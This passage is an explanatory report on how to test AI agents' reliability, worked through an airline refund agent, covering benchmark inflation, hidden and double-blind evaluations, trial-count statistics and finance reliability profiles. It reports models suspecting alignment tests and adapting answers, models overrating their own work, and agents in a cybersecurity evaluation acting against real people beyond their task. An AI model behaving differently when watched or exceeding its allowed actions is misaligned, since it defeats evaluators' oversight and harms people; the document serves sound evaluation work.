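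The models often stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is another reason not to let an agent grade itself. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, they usually compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

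Epoch's tasks come from a single research group and require far more judgment than a refund request with a clear rule, so the score of an airline's agent may not be inflated by a similar amount. The airline can measure the inflation by grading the agent on a sample of its customers' requests.

### When an agent recognises a test

An agent can also do well on realistic tasks because it suspects that someone is testing it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has similarly warned that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety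 tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

The 96% doesn't show how far a score is off. Let a be the share of test conversations in which the agent suspects a test, and b the share of real conversations in which it does. If its success rate is u when it suspects a test and v when it doesn't, then

test score − success rate in use = (a − b)(u − v)

The score is misleading only if the agent suspects it is being tested more or less often in testing than in real use, and also behaves differently when it does. The institute's figure estimates how often one model suspects a test during one kind of test. It doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test in real use, or how it behaves when it does and doesn't suspect one.

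Suppose an airline's agent suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and 10% of real ones. If it follows the refund policy 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 90% of the time otherwise, its test score will be 4.3 points higher than its rate in real conversations. The score will be accurate if the agent behaves the same either way, or if it suspects a test as often in real conversations as in test ones.

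An agent can also consider that a conversation might be a test without believing that it is, and an agent that does believe it may still act normally. A routine refund request may make an agent less suspicious than an alignment evaluation, which often puts a model in an unusual situation.

An agent's score can also be too low. If it thinks its customer is simulated, it may take less care because it believes nothing is at stake. The danger is that it mistakes a real customer for a simulated one and carelessly cancels her booking.

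Even so, an agent that suspects a test in 96% of trials is hard to evaluate. Only about 40 of 1,000 trials would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. That is too few for a precise estimate of v, and those 40 may differ from the rest in other ways. More realistic data and tool responses should help, because inconsistencies in them can reveal a test. But testers can't confirm from test results alone that the agent behaves the same way in real use.

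### Remedies and what they cost

No single remedy deals with all four problems cheaply:

| Remedy | Answers known in advance | Fitting to visible tests | Tasks unlike real work | Recognising a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Generated variants | Helps | Helps partly | No effect | No effect |
| Double-blind evaluation | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect |
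| Sampling from real use | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if the agent is working live |

**Hidden tests.** *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) recommends withholding the final tests from the coding agent. It relies on people approving the requirements to address the requirement gap, and on evidence from actual operation to address the model gap. Hiding the tests would not have been enough for the key-value store, which would also have passed hidden tests that used the same predictable values.

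Hiding every test also deprives developers of feedback. When Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent no examples of PDF translation, the agents it built scored zero on hidden cases. Agents built with two examples averaged 34.3, and those built with four did no better. Showing a few cases and hiding the rest is therefore a sensible compromise.

Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If the airline keeps choosing the version of its agent that scores best on them, it is fitting the agent to the tests even though nobody has read them. It needs another set that it uses only once, before release. Outsiders can't check secret tests for errors in the answer keys. One alternative is for an independent body to hold the tests, as in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which runs volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment.

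**Generated variants.** A program can produce new versions of a task faster than people can write them. Changing the gold member's name would defeat an agent that had memorised the conversation word for word. Changing her booking time from three days ago to 20 hours ago is a better test, because it changes the right decision from a refusal to a refund.

Each variant needs a correct answer, which code can calculate when the task follows a clear rule but not when it requires judgment. Variants from one generator also share its patterns, and an agent may learn those instead of the task, as the key-value store's developer did. Generated tasks can also be too tidy. *ClawForge* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, addresses this by including conflicts in the starting state, which most earlier suites left clean.

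**Double-blind evaluation.** Outside testers have usually had to send their questions to the model's developer, which could then train on them, or ask the developer to hand over its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot by Google DeepMind in August 2026 that avoided both. The model was tested on the questions inside a secure computing environment, which gave each side cryptographic evidence that its material stayed private.

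OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the nonprofit's software coordinated tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, another evaluator. The tests used unreleased questions from the Singapore institute and MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's answers. Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried the method in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

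Evaluators no longer have to rely on a developer's promise not to keep their questions. But the setup takes extra engineering, and the developer can't read the failures, so it can't learn from them or point out a faulty question. The pilot tested a small model on prompts. An agent would also need its tools and a simulated customer inside the secure environment, or some other way to keep the conversation private.

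**Sampling from real use.** The airline can choose real conversations at random and have staff judge whether the agent decided correctly. This is the most direct check of the premise, because the customers and the agent's surroundings are real. But nobody has recorded the right outcome in advance, so each judgment takes staff time, and the airline has to protect customers' personal data. Replaying old conversations takes less work, but a recorded customer can't react if the new agent says something different.

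The review may also come after the harm is done. A cautious airline could start by having the agent propose decisions and staff approve every action. It could then let the agent act alone on low-cost, reversible requests, while staff keep reviewing a sample of those decisions.

Realistic conditions can make a test dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used this access to act against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work only after restricting internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

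## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

An airline can run only a limited number of trials, even if the tasks are sound, the grader is accurate and the requests are realistic. Suppose its agent decides 50 out of 50 refund requests correctly. An agent with a 5% error rate has an 8% chance of doing equally well, so 50 correct decisions don't rule out an error rate that high.

### The rule of three

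If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

To make a claim with 95% confidence, testers rule out every failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

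p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Fifty trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the agent fails less than 6% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than 1% takes about 300 such trials, and less than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A test that allows no failures will reject many good agents. Testers can allow one or two if they run more trials:

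| Failures allowed | Trials needed to claim under 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see a failure and then extend the test to 473, a bad agent gets two chances to pass. Testing several versions has a similar effect. If five versions each fail 1% of the time, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them gets through 299 trials without a failure.

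### Fifty tasks run four times

An airline that runs 50 tasks four times each has 200 results, but they are not independent. An agent that misreads a task once will probably misread it again. Let ρ be the correlation between two trials at the same task, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With T tasks and k trials of each, the results are worth about

Tk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

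independent trials. Kohli's formula for panels of model graders has the same form. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ShellBench's office tasks imply a ρ of about 0.6, which would make 50 tasks run four times worth about 71 independent trials. Running each task a thousand times would raise this only to 83, while running 100 tasks four times would raise it to 143.

Each of the 50 tasks also makes up 2% of the score. One wrong answer key, or one hard task in place of an easy one, can move the score by two points no matter how many times the testers repeat the trials.

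To calculate an interval that allows for this, testers can treat each task's success rate as a single observation. If s is the standard deviation of those rates, the 95% confidence interval is about

average ± 2s/√T

Suppose the agent passes 43 tasks in all four trials, 4 tasks in two trials, and 3 tasks in none. Its average is 90% and s is 0.267, so the interval extends 7.6 points either side. Treating the results as 200 independent trials would give 4.2 points, which is much too narrow.

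This formula doesn't work when the agent passes every trial, because s is then zero. The cautious solution is to apply the rule of three to the number of tasks. Fifty tasks without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 6%, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent trials. The same caution applies to near-copies of a task, so 300 variants of the gold member's request count as far fewer than 300 separate requests.

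A 2026 NIST report, AI 800-3, applies a more flexible method, generalised linear mixed models, to results from 22 language models on three common benchmarks. The method estimates each item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source. NIST found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### The 1993 argument about life-critical software

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't establish the reliability people demand of software in aircraft or nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114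 years if they ran 10,000.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why the requirement is not excessive. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repair.

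They also calculate what a clean run is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, this observer would therefore put the chance of another 1,000 at only 50%. The same odds for a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours first.

### Which premises hold for agents

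The argument holds only if the tolerable failure rate is tiny, testing can't run much faster than real use, and there is little evidence other than the tests. It also assumes that the test inputs are typical of real use, the failure rate is constant, and the software doesn't change. These assumptions are generous, and the problem would be worse if they were false.

The tolerable failure rate for a small refund is usually not tiny, and supporting a claim that the rate is under 1% takes only hundreds of trials. The trials need not take long either, because an airline can run many copies of its agent at once. Butler and Finelli accept that slow systems can be an exception if testers can run them quickly. In their calculation, if a system receives one input a day and testers need a tenth of a second for each, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years.

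Running trials is easier than obtaining the correct answers to check them against. Butler and Finelli note that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. An airline that wants to test an agent on 3,000 different requests needs somebody to establish the correct outcome for each one.

The generous assumptions don't fit agents well. Customers who find a phrase that gets them a refund will use it again and tell others, so the failure rate can rise sharply even after a test that found no failures. The model, its instructions and its tools may also change within weeks, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier tests, as a repair does.

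The 1993 conclusion therefore doesn't rule out a claim of 99% reliability on small refunds, but it is still a serious obstacle to claims of much higher reliability. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure will probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Showing 99.999% takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, on tasks with almost no errors in the answer keys or the grading. A new model could require repeating the whole test.

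### Replies to the argument

Littlewood and Strigini found that a developer's record, a formal proof or a second safety system adds only modestly to the evidence from tests. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, or about 92%. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that they fail together. A model that checks an agent may likewise fail on the same inputs as the agent.

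Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a team that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

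**Limits on what the agent may do.** Designers can build the wider system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability the system needs has to come from separate safety mechanisms. An airline that fears a mistaken $5,000 refund can cap refunds at $500 in its payment software. Testing that cap is far easier than showing that the agent would never approve a larger refund.

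**Gradual release.** Real requests are the most realistic trials, and an airline can begin with a few of them. If Littlewood and Strigini's formula is applied to requests instead of hours, 300 correct decisions in a row give a 91% chance that the next 30 will all be correct, but only a 9% chance that the next 3,000 will be. The airline should therefore expect an error as it expands the release. Gradual release limits how many errors occur before they are noticed, so it suits reversible actions much better than actions where a single mistake would be a disaster.

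### A profile for agents in finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for turning test results into a limited permission to act. The document describes one deployed agent, including its model, tools and access rights. It also contains a claim that the agent is reliable for specified kinds of action in a specified domain, at a given level of autonomy and under given controls.

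One example is an agent that investigates alerts about suspicious bank transactions. It is allowed to read customer records, draft an explanation and recommend a decision, but an analyst has to approve it. The agent is not allowed to freeze an account, contact a customer or close a case. The profile lasts one month, or until the model, tools, controls or types of suspected crime change materially.

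The bank sets minimum results, called floors, before the test. For this agent, they include no invented facts in a draft and no attempts at certain forbidden actions, such as making a regulatory filing. Failing a safety floor blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high. The profile also records whether the bank merely asserted its claims, tested them itself or had an independent assessor test them. The profile's headline rating is that of its weakest part, so strong evidence about the agent's permissions can't compensate for weak evidence about its controls.

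Hsu and colleagues do not say how many times a bank should repeat each test. This is a serious gap, because a floor of "no forbidden actions" means little without a specified number of trials. An agent that attempts a forbidden action in nearly 10% of cases could still complete thirty runs without attempting one. The proposal is still a working draft, and the next step is to try its profiles on real agents.

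### Should requirements rise with autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable when it works alone.

This assumes the person really checks. Hsu and colleagues point out that reviewers of a competent system tend to become slow and approve by reflex. They would count an agent as more autonomous if the approval log shows staff accept everything. A bank can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, blocking it before it takes effect, and recording whether anyone objects.

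Autonomy is also only part of the risk. Considering actions alone, Hsu and colleagues rate an autonomous agent that can only read data as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The amount of testing required should therefore depend on both the harm an action could do and the chance that someone would stop it.

### One overall score or separate floors

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score so that people can compare agents. A buyer with a dozen metrics will have to combine them somehow, and a published formula at least makes the weights visible. A single number also makes progress easier to follow over several years.

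But an average can hide a low score. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 on the three properties has the same average as one that scores 0.80 on each. If the 0.50 is for robustness, the first agent may go wrong whenever a customer rephrases a request. Developers can also raise the average by improving whichever property is easiest to improve. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the metrics separate, and Rabanser and colleagues advise users to examine the ones that matter most for their application.

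Choosing weights is difficult even for a standards body. NIST has piloted an index called CoRIx but still plans to explore how to weight its indicators and how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the result.

Floors have drawbacks too. If a good agent has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent floors, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. An agent that narrowly misses one floor fails, however good it is otherwise. Floors are still better for deciding whether to release an agent, because they prevent one property from compensating for a dangerous weakness in another. An overall score is more useful for choosing between agents that have passed, especially if its weights reflect how much harm each kind of error would do.

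### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance that NIST released in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, for agents as well as language models. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University objected that it concentrates on capabilities and asked NIST to make reliability an objective too.

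Guidance specific to agents is still scattered. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes agent evaluations because they raise additional questions about reliability, software and test environments. It refers readers to AI 800-2, to a protocol from METR and to the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

NIST also has a draft method for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method as suitable for agents. Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages as setting objectives, designing evaluations for the context, taking measurements and questioning the resulting evidence.

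An airline or a bank has to decide for itself what error rate it can tolerate from an AI agent. Hsu and colleagues note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework contains no metric or threshold. US banking agencies also left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models.

### The refund agent from start to finish

As before, a wrong refund costs $200 and asking staff costs $10, so the agent is cheaper than asking staff if it wrongly approves fewer than 5% of the requests it should refuse. For safety, the airline sets the limit at 1%, which is an average cost of $2 per request that should be refused. Wrong refusals are easier to correct, so the airline lets the agent wrongly refuse up to 3% of the requests it should approve.

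It draws 836 varied requests from the past year, 628 that the policy forbids and 208 that it allows, and two members of staff independently record the right decision for each. It also writes 124 requests with missing or conflicting facts, which the agent should pass to staff. Before any trial runs, the airline fixes these floors:

| Property | Trials | Floor | Claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
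| Correct refusals | 628 forbidden requests, once each | At most 2 approved | Under 1% wrongly approved |
| Correct approvals | 208 allowed requests, once each | At most 2 refused | Under 3% wrongly refused |
| Consistency | 124 of these requests, four more times each | At most 2 get mixed decisions | Under 5% get mixed decisions in five attempts |
| Robustness | Another 124, reworded | At most 2 decisions change | Under 5% change |
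| Knowing when to ask | 124 unclear requests, once each | At most 2 not passed to staff | Under 5% not passed on |
| Severity | All trials | No change to another customer's booking | Under 0.4% of requests like these |

That makes 1,580 trials on 960 different requests. If each trial costs 50 cents, the total is $790. Two staff judgments per request, at $10 per judgment, cost $19,200. The airline can reuse those judgments after a model update, as long as its developers haven't tuned the agent to the requests.

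The floor on severity alone is much too weak. An error rate of 0.3% would mean 300 changes to the wrong customer's booking in 100,000 requests, and the airline can't run enough trials to rule out such rare errors. It therefore restricts the cancellation tool to the logged-in customer's bookings and caps each refund at $500. It tests these restrictions separately, including by deliberately trying to bypass them.

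Suppose the agent wrongly approves one forbidden request and meets every other floor. The airline can then claim that this version of the agent, under these restrictions, wrongly approves fewer than 1% of forbidden requests when requests are like last year's. If the agent had wrongly approved three, the airline would have to repair it and test it on new requests, because the developers would have studied the old ones.

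After the agent passes, staff approve all its actions for the first 300 live requests. If this goes well, the agent may issue refunds of up to $200 without approval, while staff review 200 randomly chosen decisions a week. The airline suspends this permission and investigates if five or more of those decisions are wrong. If the true error rate is 0.5%, this rule has about a 17% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule has a 72% chance of detecting the increase in any one week.

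The airline also decides in advance what will trigger a retest:

- A new model, new instructions, a changed tool or a looser restriction requires the full test.
- A change in the refund policy requires staff to relabel the affected requests and run them again.
- A new kind of request, such as refunds after a storm, goes to staff until the agent has passed a test on it.
- A change in the grader, which the anchor set should reveal, requires the airline to regrade the stored trajectories.
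- A change to the wrong customer's booking suspends the agent immediately, because it means that a restriction has failed.
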